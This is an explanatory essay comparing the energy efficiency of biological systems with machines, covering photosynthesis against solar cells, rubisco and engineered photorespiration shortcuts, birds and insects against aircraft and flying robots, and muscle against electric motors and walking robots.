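In dim light, a healthy leaf uses nearly every photon it absorbs. The photon's energy passes to a reaction centre, a cluster of pigments and proteins, where it moves an electron from one molecule to another. This step, called charge separation, drives all the chemistry that follows. *Comparing Photosynthetic and Photovoltaic Efficiencies and Recognizing the Potential for Improvement* (Blankenship, Tiede and Barber, 2011) puts the efficiency of charge separation at almost 100 per cent under the best conditions, but reports that crops rarely store more than 1 per cent of the energy in a year's sunlight.

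Both figures can be right because the first counts only the photons that a leaf absorbs, while the second compares the energy in the harvested plant with all the sunlight that fell on the field.

### Where the sunlight goes

Zhu, Long and Ort (2010), in *Improving Photosynthetic Efficiency for Greater Yield*, calculated the smallest possible loss at each stage for C3 and C4 leaves at 30°C in the air of the time. C3 plants, such as wheat, rice and soybean, turn carbon dioxide directly into a three-carbon compound. C4 plants, such as maize and sugar cane, first make a four-carbon compound, which they use to concentrate carbon dioxide deep inside the leaf.

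| Energy remaining, out of 100 units of sunlight | C3 | C4 |
|---|---|---|
| In wavelengths the leaf can use | 48.7 | 48.7 |
| After reflection and light passing through | 43.8 | 43.8 |
| After the extra energy of blue photons turns to heat | 37.2 | 37.2 |
| Available to do chemical work | 23.4 | 23.4 |
| Stored in sugar | 12.6 | 8.5 |
| After photorespiration | 6.5 | 8.5 |
| After respiration | 4.6 | 6.0 |

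Plants lose the most energy at the first step, because they use only light with wavelengths between about 400 and 700 nanometres. More than half of the sun's energy lies outside that range, mostly in the infrared. Leaves also reflect or let through about a tenth of the usable light, which is why they look green. A blue photon carries up to 75 per cent more energy than a red one, but the reaction centres use only as much energy as a red photon carries, so the excess turns to heat almost at once. Thermodynamics then limits the work that can be done with the remaining energy to 63 per cent of it.

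Making sugar from one molecule of carbon dioxide takes at least eight photons. Eight moles of red photons supply 874 kilojoules of usable energy, and the sugar they produce holds 477, or 55 per cent. C4 plants need twelve photons, because concentrating the carbon dioxide takes extra ATP. C3 plants don't need this extra ATP, but they lose about half their stored energy to photorespiration, a repair process that follows a mistake by the enzyme rubisco. Every plant also burns some of its sugar to grow and maintain itself. Zhu and colleagues assumed that this takes 30 per cent, the lowest share reported for major crops.

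The totals of 4.6 and 6.0 per cent are constrained limits, since they take most of the plant's machinery as given. Leaves do not use infrared light, but this is not a physical limit, because some bacteria have pigments that absorb out to about 1,100 nanometres. Plants also use two light-driven systems in series, which compete for light because they absorb roughly the same colours. According to Blankenship and colleagues, this competition cuts efficiency nearly in half compared with two systems tuned to different colours. They suspect that photosynthetic organisms inherited some of their poorly matched components from ancestors that did not use light for energy.

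### What crops achieve

Zhu and colleagues describe a soybean crop in Illinois that turned about 1.5 per cent of the sunlight it intercepted into plant material, a third of the C3 maximum. Over the season the crop intercepted 89 per cent of the usable light and put 60 per cent of its stored energy into seeds. Breeders had brought those two quantities close to their limits, but photosynthesis remained far below its own. Some wild and little-bred grasses come closer to their maximum. A C4 grass in the Amazon and another at the latitude of southern England each stored about 3.8 per cent, nearly two-thirds of the C4 maximum.

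Much of the shortfall occurs in bright light. At low intensities a leaf uses more than 80 per cent of the photons it absorbs, but this falls to about 25 per cent in half of full sunlight and below 10 per cent in full sunlight. The reaction centres could supply more energy than the later chemistry can handle, so the leaf releases the excess as heat, while the leaves underneath get too little light. A field of paler plants with steeper leaves would spread the light more evenly and store more of its energy.

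A wild plant would not necessarily benefit from that arrangement, because taking more light than it can use also shades its neighbours. Selection favours plants that leave more offspring than their competitors, even if the whole stand grows less, so this competition partly explains the low efficiency of a field.

Selection has also had little time to respond to the rise in carbon dioxide. Its concentration in the air averaged about 220 parts per million for the past 400,000 years and began to rise only with industrialization. When researchers raised it from 380 to 550 parts per million around the Illinois soybeans, photosynthesis increased by 23 per cent and seed yield by 15 per cent. Some plant scientists had doubted that faster photosynthesis would increase yields at all.

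### The limit for a solar cell

Solar cells lose energy in similar ways. In a semiconductor such as silicon, a photon needs a minimum energy, the bandgap, to free an electron. Silicon's bandgap corresponds to a wavelength of about 1,100 nanometres, and photons with longer wavelengths pass through. A green photon at 550 nanometres has twice the energy required, and the surplus half becomes heat. A material with a larger bandgap loses less energy as heat from each photon it absorbs, but it absorbs fewer photons.

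In 1961 the physicists William Shockley and Hans Queisser calculated the highest efficiency that a solar cell with one light-absorbing material, called a single-junction cell, could reach with the best choice of bandgap. They included a further loss that no design can remove. Anything that absorbs light must also emit it, so some of the freed electrons fall back and release their energy as light, which keeps the cell's voltage below the value its bandgap would suggest. LONGi (2026), a Chinese manufacturer, gives this Shockley–Queisser limit as 33.7 per cent in ordinary sunlight. Physicists put the limit for silicon at about 29.4 per cent, because its bandgap is slightly too small and its electrons also lose energy to one another.

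The best silicon cell now reaches 96 per cent of silicon's limit. Bellini (2026) reports the result, from September 2026, in *Longi sets 28.29% world record for single-junction silicon solar cell efficiency*. *Solar Cell Efficiency Tables (Version 66)* (Green, Dunlop and colleagues, 2025) lists an efficiency of 29.1 per cent for gallium arsenide, whose bandgap is nearer the ideal.

Solar cells that stack materials with different bandgaps can exceed the Shockley–Queisser limit, which assumes a single bandgap. In a tandem cell, the top layer has a large bandgap and absorbs blue and green light, while red and infrared light pass through to a second layer with a smaller bandgap. Less of the photons' energy is then lost as heat. Silicon under a layer of perovskite, a type of crystal that is cheap to deposit as a thin film, could in theory reach 43 per cent efficiency, and LONGi announced a cell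 at 35.5 per cent in July 2026. Researchers at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory had already reached 39.5 per cent in 2022 with a three-layer cell made of more expensive materials. Adding ever more layers would raise the thermodynamic limit to about 66 per cent without concentrating the sunlight.

These are laboratory records, many of them for cells no bigger than a fingernail. Complete panels are slightly less efficient. In pv magazine's *All solar cell efficiencies at a glance* (2026), the best large silicon panel converts 26.4 per cent of the light, and the best large tandem panel converts 29.4 per cent.

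### Comparing fuel with fuel

Comparing a panel's 26 per cent with a crop's 1 per cent understates the crop's efficiency. The plant stores its energy in a lasting form, whereas the panel's electricity has to be used immediately. The panel's rating also applies to bright sunshine, while the crop's figure covers a whole year, including months when nothing grows.

Blankenship and colleagues corrected for this by making the panel produce fuel too. They imagined using its electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen, which stores almost exactly as much energy per electron as making sugar does. In 2011 a typical panel converted 18 per cent of sunlight. Its average over a year was about 95 per cent of its rating, and a good electrolyser, the device that splits the water, was 80 per cent efficient:

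0.18 × 0.95 × 0.80 ≈ 14 per cent.

The panels' voltage rarely matches what the electrolyser needs, and allowing for this reduced the result to 10 or 11 per cent. The same calculation with the best silicon panel of 2026 gives 14 to 16 per cent. Over a year, the artificial system therefore stores at least ten times as much energy as a typical crop.

The gap is much smaller when plants are growing fast. For short periods in good conditions, C3 crops have stored 3.5 per cent of the energy in sunlight and C4 crops 4.3 per cent, within a factor of about three of the 2011 panel and electrolyser. Most of the annual difference therefore comes from bare fields, young plants and bad weather rather than from the molecules in the leaf.

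Hydrogen is also a much simpler product than a plant. A leaf collects carbon dioxide from air that contains only about 0.04 per cent of it and builds thousands of different compounds. In 2021, Dorian Leger and colleagues calculated how much food people could produce by using solar electricity to feed edible microbes. The microbes would yield more than ten times as much protein per hectare as any staple crop, but only about twice as many calories. The advantage of the artificial route shrinks as it has to do more of the tasks that a plant does.

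### Rubisco

Rubisco attaches carbon dioxide to a five-carbon sugar, and almost all the carbon in living things entered them through this reaction. The enzyme is so slow that leaves need a lot of it, often a quarter or more of their protein. The cells of well-fertilised crops may have no room for more.

It also confuses oxygen with carbon dioxide. The ratio of correct reactions to mistakes is

correct / mistaken = S × [CO₂] / [O₂],

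where the brackets stand for concentrations in the leaf's fluid and S, the specificity, measures how strongly the enzyme prefers carbon dioxide. In a typical C3 plant S is about 90, and dissolved oxygen is about 30 times as concentrated as carbon dioxide. Rubisco therefore makes about one mistake for every three correct reactions.

Each mistake creates a toxic by-product, which the plant recycles through photorespiration. This process takes the energy of about nine photons and releases half a molecule of carbon dioxide. Three correct reactions and one mistake therefore use 3 × 8 + 9 = 33 photons for a net gain of 2.5 molecules, or about 13 photons per molecule. Zhu and colleagues give the same figure for a C3 plant at 25°C, compared with eight if rubisco made no mistakes. The loss in their account is larger because it is calculated at 30°C, and warmth makes the problem worse.

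In 2006 Guillaume Tcherkez, Graham Farquhar and John Andrews argued that rubisco performs poorly because of a trade-off in which greater selectivity makes the enzyme slower. Carbon dioxide and oxygen are both small molecules with few features for an enzyme to bind, so rubisco can distinguish them only during the reaction. To favour carbon dioxide, it has to bind the half-finished product tightly, which slows the next step. The few species that biochemists had measured seemed to fit this pattern, and the three concluded that every rubisco might be almost perfectly adapted to its surroundings.

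That conclusion rested on about 20 organisms. When Avi Flamholz and colleagues repeated the analysis in 2019 with about 300, the link between speed and selectivity was much weaker. Jacques Bouvier and colleagues found in 2021 that relatedness explained part of the remaining link, since closely related plants have similar enzymes whether or not a trade-off exists. Tcherkez and Farquhar disputed this interpretation.

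In the larger survey, more than 95 per cent of the enzymes completed between 1 and 10 reactions a second, a narrow range after billions of years of evolution, so the survey did not show that rubisco is easy to improve. A later search through little-studied bacteria found a rubisco that completes 22 a second, several times faster than a plant's, but it comes from an organism that lives where oxygen is scarce. Some red algae have a rubisco about twice as selective as a crop's and not much slower, so crops do not have the best existing version. All rubiscos descend from one ancestor, which probably existed before there was much oxygen to interfere with it. A survey of its descendants therefore cannot show whether still better versions are chemically impossible or just hard to evolve from that starting point.

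### A shortcut through photorespiration

Even if rubisco cannot improve, plants could use less energy to process its by-product. Photorespiration sends the by-product through three compartments of the cell and releases its carbon dioxide far from the rubisco that could use it. In 2019 Paul South and colleagues gave tobacco plants a shorter route. The best version used one enzyme from a green alga and one from pumpkin to break the by-product down inside the chloroplast, the compartment that contains rubisco. The team also partly blocked the channel that normally carries the by-product out. In field trials, the engineered plants grew more than 40 per cent heavier than ordinary ones.

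Later trials have mostly found smaller gains. Amanda Cavanagh and colleagues reported in 2022 that tobacco with this shortcut produced 11 per cent more biomass than ordinary plants at normal temperatures and 26 per cent more in plots heated by 5°C. The larger benefit in the heated plots makes sense because rubisco makes more mistakes at higher temperatures. Potatoes with the same pathway yielded about 30 per cent more tubers in a season with heatwaves. A different shortcut in rice increased the grain harvest by 7 to 27 per cent in one season but was unreliable in others, when fewer grains filled.

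This is unusually direct evidence that photosynthesis has room for improvement, because researchers changed the design, using enzymes that had already evolved in other species, and the plants grew more. But a gain of 11 to 40 per cent is at most 0.15 of an order of magnitude, far less than the gap in efficiency between a crop and a solar panel. The plants also grew in weeded and fertilised fields, so their extra weight doesn't show that the change would be an advantage in the wild, where photorespiration may help plants to take up nitrogen and to survive sudden bright light.

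### Building the collector

Efficiency also leaves out the energy needed to make the leaf or the panel. A square metre of thin crop leaf contains roughly 50 grams of dry matter, which takes about 75 grams of sugar to build. In good light the leaf can make about 15 grams of sugar a day, so it replaces the sugar used to build it in about five days. A silicon panel in Europe takes around a year to generate as much energy as it took to make.

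The panel eventually catches up, because it lasts for 25 years or more and most crop leaves die within a few months. But a leaf repairs itself, continually replacing a protein in its reaction centres that strong light destroys, and a plant can use its surplus to grow more leaves. Duckweed, a small floating plant, can double in area in two or three days. Solar panels would need about eight months to double, even if all their output went into making more panels and factories and materials were no obstacle. Duckweed can therefore double roughly 100 times as fast.

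## Flying animals and aircraft

Aircraft fly faster, higher and further than any animal and carry much heavier loads, but animals compare much better on energy use. An albatross flying under its own power would need about as much energy per kilogram per kilometre as an airliner. No flying robot lighter than a gram can yet stay up for more than a few minutes on its own battery.

### Speed, height, load and range

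| | Best animal | Best aircraft | Aircraft's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed in level flight | 112 km/h (common swift) | 3,530 km/h (SR-71 jet) | 32 times |
| Height | 11,300 metres (a vulture that hit an airliner) | 29,500 metres (Helios, a solar-powered drone) | 2.6 times |
| Load | about 7 kilograms (bald eagle) | 150 tonnes (An-124 freighter) | about 20,000 times |
| Distance on one load of fuel | 13,560 km (bar-tailed godwit) | 41,467 km (GlobalFlyer) | 3 times |

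A peregrine falcon can exceed 300 km/h, but only in a dive. Some biologists have reported bats flying level at 160 km/h, though others dispute this. Jets fly much faster than either speed.

Aircraft carry heavier loads than flying animals mostly because they are larger. According to AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of Boeing 747-400* (2020), the airliner weighs 184 tonnes empty and up to 397 tonnes at take-off, so it can lift about 1.2 times its empty weight in fuel, passengers and freight. In 1998 Theunis Piersma and Robert Gill examined young godwits that had hit a radar dome in Alaska as they set out across the Pacific. Fat made up 55 per cent of the birds' weight, which is also about 1.2 times the weight of everything else. An ordinary airliner has roughly the same range as a godwit. The GlobalFlyer flew farther, going round the world and beyond in 2006, but it consisted of little more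 than fuel tanks and wings.

### Eleven fliers compared on energy

The research group AI Impacts compared two animals and nine machines in *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020), hoping to learn how future AI might compare with biological minds. The group started with the Boeing 747, the wandering albatross and the monarch butterfly. It then looked for machines that use little fuel, and found a pedal-powered aircraft that had crossed the English Channel and a model aeroplane that had crossed the Atlantic on a gallon of petrol. It also added several other planes, for reasons it described as "now obscure".

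The group estimated each flier's energy use from published figures. The 747 burns 10.77 kilograms of fuel per kilometre, which releases 474 megajoules. For the albatross, *Energy efficiency of wandering albatross flight* (Fernandez, 2020) combined an average ground speed of 12 metres a second with an energy use of 2.35 times the resting rate, or about 50 watts. Where sources disagreed, they calculated both an optimistic and a pessimistic score.

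The table gives both of the study's measures. The last column converts the second measure into cost of transport, the energy used per unit of weight per unit of distance. A lower value is better.

| Flier | Distance per energy (m/kJ) | Mass × distance per energy (kg·m/J) | Cost of transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wandering albatross | 240 | 1.4–3.0 | 0.03–0.07 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.0021 | 0.39–0.83 | 0.12–0.26 |
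| Airbus A320 | 0.0078 | 0.33–0.61 | 0.17–0.31 |
| P-51 Mustang, a 1940s fighter | 0.073–0.092 | 0.25–0.50 | 0.20–0.41 |
| Gossamer Albatross, pedal-powered | 2–4.6 | 0.19–0.46 | 0.22–0.54 |
| Vickers Vimy, a 1910s bomber | 0.025–0.05 | 0.08–0.25 | 0.41–1.3 |
| Monarch butterfly | 100,000–600,000 | 0.065–0.36 | 0.28–1.6 |
| Spirit of Butts' Farm, a model aeroplane | 32 | 0.09–0.16 | 0.64–1.2 |
| Paramotor, a paraglider with a propeller | 0.36 | 0.06–0.10 | 1.0–1.8 |
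| Wright Model B | 0.10–0.21 | 0.04–0.12 | 0.85–2.8 |
| Wright Flyer | 0.08–0.18 | 0.02–0.06 | 1.7–4.6 |

*Flights of wonder*, the post that announced the results, summed them up as "Evolution mostly won." Both the albatross and the monarch flew farther per unit of energy than every machine, and the monarch beat the best machine by a factor of 3,000 to 20,000. The gap was smaller when the measure included mass. The albatross then beat the 747 by a factor of two to eight, several machines beat the monarch, and the average scores were all within two orders of magnitude of each other.

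AI Impacts called this weak evidence about what animals or aircraft could achieve, because the sample was small and none of the eleven was designed or selected purely for these measures. An albatross also has to feed and breed, and the paramotor pilot was trying to break a record that required a paramotor. But the group thought the narrow spread on the second measure might indicate some natural range that would be hard to leave.

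### Why a butterfly goes so far on a kilojoule

Energy divided by distance is a force, and the force needed to keep something flying is roughly proportional to its weight. If two fliers have the same cost of transport and one is a thousand times lighter, the lighter one will fly a thousand times further on a kilojoule.

A monarch weighs about 0.6 grams. The model aeroplane's two scores imply that it weighs 3 to 5 kilograms, or 4,500 to 8,300 times as much. This difference in weight could account for nearly all of the butterfly's advantage. The monarch also goes 50 million to 290 million times further per kilojoule than the 747, but the 747 weighs 300 million to 660 million times as much, which more than accounts for the difference.

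### Lift and drag

The second measure has a narrower spread because weight largely cancels out. Consider a glider descending steadily at an angle θ below the horizontal. Its weight, mg, has to balance two forces from the air, which are lift (L), at right angles to its path, and drag (D), directly backwards:

L = mg cos θ and D = mg sin θ, and so L/D = 1/tan θ.

In still air, a glider descending steadily at an angle θ below the horizontal travels 1/tan θ metres forward for each metre it sinks. This number equals its lift-to-drag ratio, so a glider with a ratio of 20 travels 20 metres forward for each metre of height it loses.

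In level flight an engine has to overcome the drag, which is the weight divided by L/D. If the engine turns a fraction η of its fuel's energy into useful work, then

cost of transport = 1/(η × L/D).

UBC's *Air Transport*, from the University of British Columbia, uses a lift-to-drag ratio of 17 and an engine efficiency of one-third for the 747. These give a cost of transport of 0.18, in the middle of AI Impacts' range. The same quantities determine how far a flier can go:

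range ≈ (energy per kilogram of fuel / g) × fuel's share of the weight × L/D × η.

For the 747 this is 4,600 km × 0.44 × 17 × 1/3, or about 11,400 km. Body fat holds almost as much energy per kilogram as jet fuel, and fuel makes up a similar share of a godwit's weight when it sets out, which helps explain why the bird and the plane have similar ranges.

The best lift-to-drag ratio depends mainly on shape. David MacKay's book on sustainable energy, which the website Life Itself reproduces, splits the force needed for flight into two parts:

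force = ½cρAv² + ½(mg)²/(ρv²Aₛ).

The first part is ordinary drag, which rises with speed v. Here ρ is the density of the air, A is the flier's frontal area and c is lower for more streamlined shapes. The second part comes from pushing air down to stay up, and it falls with speed because a faster wing meets more air each second. Aₛ is the cross-section of the air that the wings push down, and is roughly the square of the wingspan. The total is smallest when the two parts are equal, which gives

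best L/D = √(Aₛ/(cA)).

A flier can therefore save energy with long wings and a slim body, whatever its weight. The best sailplanes have wingspans of about 30 metres and lift-to-drag ratios of around 70, four times the 747's. An airliner can't easily have this shape, because it needs a wide cabin and wings that fit at an airport gate.

We have only theoretical estimates of the albatross's lift-to-drag ratio. Colin Pennycuick estimated it at about 23, but Harvey and Inman (2021), in *Aerodynamic efficiency of gliding birds vs comparable UAVs*, note that another model gave a figure 40 per cent lower, about 14. The albatross's ratio is probably close to an airliner's and far below a sailplane's.

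Among fliers of the same shape, the best speed rises as the sixth root of weight. One that is 64 times heavier has to fly twice as fast, and needs twice as much power per kilogram. Muscle delivers about the same power per kilogram in large and small birds, so birds above a certain weight can't fly. The heaviest flying birds today weigh about 20 kilograms. Engines deliver much more power per kilogram than muscle, so aircraft can be much larger and faster than birds without using less energy to move each kilogram one kilometre.

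### Energy from the wind

In the AI Impacts study, the albatross has a cost of transport of 0.03 to 0.07, which is too low for a bird flying under its own power. Muscles turn at most about a quarter of the energy they use into work, so even with a lift-to-drag ratio of 23, an albatross relying only on its muscles would have a cost of transport of 0.17, almost the same as the 747's. At least 60 per cent of the energy must therefore have come from a source other than the bird's muscles.

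An albatross gets energy from the wind, which AI Impacts deliberately left out of its totals. Wind blows more slowly just above the sea than higher up. The bird climbs into the wind, gaining airspeed as it meets faster air, then turns and dives downwind to repeat the cycle. In 2021 a model glider with no engine reached 882 km/h in the same way, by circling between fast and slow air behind a ridge.

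The monarch's score also depends on the wind. AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of monarch butterfly flight* (2020) had no direct measurement of the energy a monarch uses in flight, so it used a figure from another butterfly, which comes to 0.14 watts at a monarch's weight. The high estimate assumes that the monarch spends 85 per cent of its time soaring on rising air, which takes little more energy than resting. The monarch would then average 3.8 metres and 0.0064 joules per second, or 595 metres per joule. But the 85 per cent comes from a single day in September, the best for soaring that the observers recorded.

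The low estimate assumes that the monarch soars half the time and flaps hard the rest, at 50 km/h over the ground. A monarch flaps through the air at about 40 km/h, so the estimate probably also includes a tailwind. Without wind, it would travel about 80 metres per joule when flapping hard and 140 when cruising. Its score on the second measure would then be 0.05 to 0.09, about the same as the Wright Model B of 1910.

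Wind can also hinder the butterfly. University of Toronto Mississauga's *Tactics and Vectors 98/99* considers a monarch that spends half its time circling to gain height, drifting with the wind as it circles. At a gliding speed of 9 to 13 km/h, it would average only 4.5 to 6.5 km/h towards its destination, and a headwind of 7 km/h would carry it backwards.

A later addition to the collection, AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of Airbus Zephyr S* (2022), has the opposite problem, because it overstates the aircraft's efficiency. The Zephyr is a 75-kilogram solar-powered drone that flew 56,000 kilometres without landing. AI Impacts divided that distance by the energy in one full battery, leaving out the solar energy collected during the flight, and got 112 kilogram-metres per joule, at least 37 times the albatross's figure. Even with perfect motors, this would require a lift-to-drag ratio of more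 than 1,000.

The drone scored so well because its solar panels recharged the battery every day for about two months. If the Zephyr emptied its battery each night and used the same amount of energy by day, its score with solar energy included would be about 0.9, slightly better than the 747's best. But leaving out sunlight is as reasonable as leaving out the wind energy that the albatross uses. The Zephyr easily beats the albatross if we count only the energy a flier carries or eats, while the albatross loses most or all of its lead over the 747 if we count all the energy it uses.

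### Birds and drones of the same size

Small fliers have a further handicap because the air's viscosity affects them more. The Reynolds number, which is lower when viscosity matters more, is the density of the air times the flier's speed times the width of its wing from front to back, divided by the air's viscosity. An airliner's is in the tens of millions, while Harvey and Inman found values from about 15,000 to 520,000 for gliding birds. Below about 70,000, the smooth layer of air next to a wing tends to break away and not reattach, which greatly increases drag. A small flier will therefore usually have a lower lift-to-drag ratio than a large one of the same shape, so comparing a swift's ratio directly with a sailplane's is unfair to the swift.

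Harvey and Inman compared birds with drones of similar size. The most reliable lift-to-drag ratios for birds come from tilting wind tunnels, in which researchers find the shallowest angle at which a live bird will glide. The highest, for a swift and a jackdaw, were about 13. The true maximums may be higher, since a bird may start flapping before it reaches its limit. Most of the drones had ratios between 3 and 14, but one reached 18 and an unpowered glider reached 24.

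At the higher Reynolds numbers, at least one drone glided more efficiently than every bird measured in a wind tunnel, though nobody has tested an albatross that way. The birds were much more efficient at the lower Reynolds numbers, but only one drone there had a published figure, and its designers wanted it to be cheap, disposable and easy to stack. Harvey and Inman found no definitive evidence that any gliding bird is more or less efficient than a comparable drone.

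Birds' wings also differ in how well their shapes suit the way they fly. *Theoretical morphospace reveals mixed optimisation of the avian wing planform for flight style* (Walters, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the outlines of 1,139 birds' wings with a grid of computer-generated ones. Hummingbirds' wings were 94 to 97 per cent similar to the best outline for agile hovering. The wings of albatrosses and other ocean soarers were on average 65 per cent similar to the best outline for flying a given distance on little energy.

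The 65 per cent figure depends on the range of wing shapes tested, so it should not be read as a measure of wasted energy. Longer, thinner wings always scored higher on this test, and the grid extended only 20 per cent beyond the range of real birds, so the "best" outline was at the edge of the grid. A wider grid would have made the albatross look worse. Longer wings would also make it harder for an albatross to take off and land, which it has to do to breed.

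### Hovering and insect-sized robots

Hummingbirds can be compared directly with a helicopter of similar size. Kruyt, Quicazán-Rubio and colleagues (2014) spun 26 wings from 12 kinds of hummingbird like rotor blades and measured their lift and the power they needed (*Hummingbird wing efficacy depends on aspect ratio and compares with helicopter rotors*). They did the same with the blades of the Black Hornet, a 16-gram military helicopter. Stanford Engineering's *Hummingbirds vs. helicopters* reports that the blades were as efficient as the average hummingbird wing, but that the best wings, from Anna's hummingbird, were about 27 per cent more efficient.

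The experiment tested only the wings. Hummingbirds flap their wings, which takes roughly twice as much energy as spinning them. By these figures, Anna's hummingbird needs about 50% more power than the helicopter's rotor to support the same weight. But Nature World News reported that David Lentink, who led the research, said drones were not even close to hummingbirds at coping with gusts or steering through clutter.

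Machines fall further behind animals at the size of insects. Friction wastes more of an electric motor's power as the motor shrinks, so the smallest robots use materials that bend when a voltage is applied. *A 26-Gram Tailless Butterfly-Inspired Flapping-Wing Robot with Onboard Attitude Control* (2026) describes the lightest butterfly-inspired robot reported to fly for long without a cable. It weighs more than 40 times as much as a monarch butterfly, and its designers could not make it smaller with the motors and batteries available.

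Lighter robots have had to give up some capabilities. The 1.29-gram machine in *Controlled Flight of an Insect-Scale Flapping-Wing Robot* (2026) hovers and follows a path using only its own sensors and computer, but it doesn't yet carry its own power supply. A human operator directed it past obstacles and onto a sunflower. In October 2026, Lu, Chen and colleagues, in *An untethered sub-gram flapping-wing flight system*, reported a 0.98-gram robot that carries a battery and flew for just over four minutes. It can hold a set height, which cuts the battery life to about two minutes, but it can't steer around obstacles.

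The robot uses about 0.4 watts per gram, similar to a hovering honeybee, so its wings are not the main problem. Some larger designs lift much more per watt. The CoulombFly, a 4.2-gram sunlight-powered rotorcraft described in the review *Habitat‐Specific Design Strategies for Untethered Soft Robots*, lifts about ten times as much per watt as the robot, partly because its rotor is about 20 centimetres across and moves a lot of air slowly.

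The small robot lacks a good store of energy. Its battery and electronics make up more than half its weight, and the circuit that drives the wings loses 55 per cent of the power it receives. *An Insect-Scale Flapping-Wing Micro Aerial Vehicle Inspired by Tumblers* describes an earlier robot that could stay in the air for more than 40 minutes with power from a cable. A monarch butterfly can carry 140 milligrams of fat, enough for about 11 hours of powered flight. Gram for gram, that fat holds about 100 times as much energy as the small robot's battery.

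## Muscles, legs and biological materials against machines

Motors and batteries work badly at the size of an insect, but larger electric motors deliver far more power per kilogram than any muscle. The most powerful muscle yet measured is the breast muscle of the blue-breasted quail, which powers the bird's explosive take-off when it flees danger. *Adaptations for extremely high muscular power output* (Askew, 2023) reports that this muscle produces about 400 watts per kilogram averaged over a wingbeat, with a peak of 1,200. The British manufacturer YASA (2025) tested a 12.7-kilogram car motor that briefly delivered 750 kilowatts, or 59,000 watts per kilogram.

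YASA's motor is a prototype, but motors about a third as powerful for their weight are already in cars on the road. 吴长锋 (2026), in *高功率密度电驱技术攻关取得新突破*, reports 19,000 watts per kilogram for a motor that the Chinese carmaker NIO developed with partners and mass-produces. The figures below for the petrol engine and the turbine are typical values.

| Motor | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|
| Human biceps, continuous | 50 |
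| Quail breast muscle, average over a wingbeat | 400 |
| Petrol car engine | about 1,000 |
| Helicopter turbine | about 7,000 |
| NIO's car motor | 19,000 |
| YASA's prototype, continuous (estimated) | 28,000 to 31,000 |

Muscle compares much better with machines on efficiency, coming within a factor of about two when both are measured from fuel to work. It turns about a quarter of the energy in food into work, while a good petrol engine manages 35 to 40 per cent and a helicopter turbine about 30. *Do robots outperform humans in human-centered domains?* gives 40 per cent for the biceps, which probably leaves out some of the energy the body uses to make ATP from food. An electric motor turns more than 90 per cent of its electricity into work, but a fuel-burning power station loses 40 to 65 per cent of the fuel's energy making that electricity.

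### Why muscle power has a ceiling

Muscle contains thick and thin protein filaments that slide past each other. The thick ones carry heads of the motor protein myosin, 294 on each half of a filament according to *Matching Mechanics and Energetics of Muscle Contraction Suggests Unconventional Chemomechanical Coupling*. A head attaches to a thin filament, pulls it a few nanometres and lets go when it binds a new ATP molecule. Researchers built an artificial version of muscle from a handful of myosin molecules, and *A myosin II nanomachine mimicking the striated muscle* estimates that only 32 available heads would match whole muscle in efficiency and in power per head. A kilogram of muscle can therefore gain power only if it holds more heads or each head delivers more power.

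Power is force multiplied by speed, but a muscle can't maximize both. To shorten quickly, it needs myosin heads that detach quickly, because heads that stay attached after pulling hold the filament back. But heads that detach quickly spend less of their time attached, so fewer are pulling at any moment. Askew gives the toadfish as an example. In its slow swimming muscle, which contracts about once a second, 70 per cent of the heads are attached when the muscle pulls without shortening, and it exerts 280 kilonewtons per square metre. The muscle that vibrates its swim bladder 200 times a second to make sound has only about 10 per cent of its heads attached and exerts 55 kilonewtons per square metre.

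We can estimate what the quail's muscle could deliver if force were the only restriction. It shortens by 23 per cent of its length, 23 times a second. At 250 kilonewtons per square metre, the low end of the usual range, and a density of 1,060 kilograms per cubic metre, the power would be

250,000 × 0.23 × 23 / 1,060 ≈ 1,250 watts per kilogram.

The quail gets about a third of that. A muscle pulls less strongly while it is shortening, and it needs time to switch on and off in every beat. To switch off, it has to pump calcium back into internal stores, so a faster muscle needs more pumps. A muscle that works for a long time needs more mitochondria, the compartments that make most of a cell's ATP. The pumps and mitochondria take up space that filaments could have filled. A grey tree frog's calling muscle is only 55 per cent filaments by volume, and it pulls less than half as hard as the frog's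 leg muscles.

Because of these trade-offs, power per kilogram rises with contraction frequency up to about 15 to 25 contractions per second, then falls. *Beyond power limits* reports that power per kilogram varies by no more than a factor of ten across animals of all sizes and ways of life. This is a constrained limit, since it applies only to muscles that use myosin.

Muscles pull about as hard for their cross-sectional area as machines that pull in a straight line. *Force per cross-sectional area from molecules to muscles* finds a force of roughly 200 kilonewtons per square metre in everything from single motor proteins to whole muscles, and these machines fit the same pattern. Electric motors get their advantage from speed. Heptinstall (2026), in *Ultra-fast 30,000-rpm motor can make your future EV lighter and cheaper*, describes a motor that turns 500 times a second. At that rate, the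 rim of a rotor 10 centimetres across would move at 157 metres a second, while a 3-centimetre fibre in the quail's muscle would shorten at about 0.2 metres a second. Unlike the fibre, the rotor also never has to stop and return to its starting position.

Much of this advantage disappears when a motor has to do a muscle's job. A robot's knee turns slowly and with a lot of force, so a fast motor needs gears, which add weight. *The biohybrid autonomous robots (BAR)* gives 170 to 500 watts per kilogram for electric actuators and 40 to 225 for muscle.

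### Legs against wheels

| Traveller | Cost of transport | Energy counted |
|---|---|---|
| Person running | 0.4 | food |
| Person walking | 0.3 | food |
| Petrol car | 0.15 | petrol |
| Person cycling | 0.08 | food |
| Electric car | 0.03 | battery |
| Freight train | 0.01 | diesel |

These are typical values on good surfaces, and they include the weight of the vehicle. The electric car's figure would be about 0.07 if we counted the fuel burned at a power station.

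Recent humanoid robots use more energy to walk than a person does. In *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion*, Choi, Kim and Kim (2026) measured the energy used per unit of weight and distance by the Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid, and found values of 0.44 to 0.58, counting only the power at its joints. *Comparative Study on Agility, Efficiency, and Impact Absorption of Bipedal Robots* (2026) gives 0.64 for a two-legged robot with powered toes and 0.78 for the same design without them. Even with toes, nearly half of the power became heat in the motors' windings.

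Part of the human advantage comes from the Achilles tendon, which acts as a spring. It stretches as the foot takes the body's weight and returns the energy as the foot pushes off. The ankles supply 40 to 50 per cent of the positive work in human walking, compared with about 11 per cent in the best version of the G1 that Choi's group simulated.

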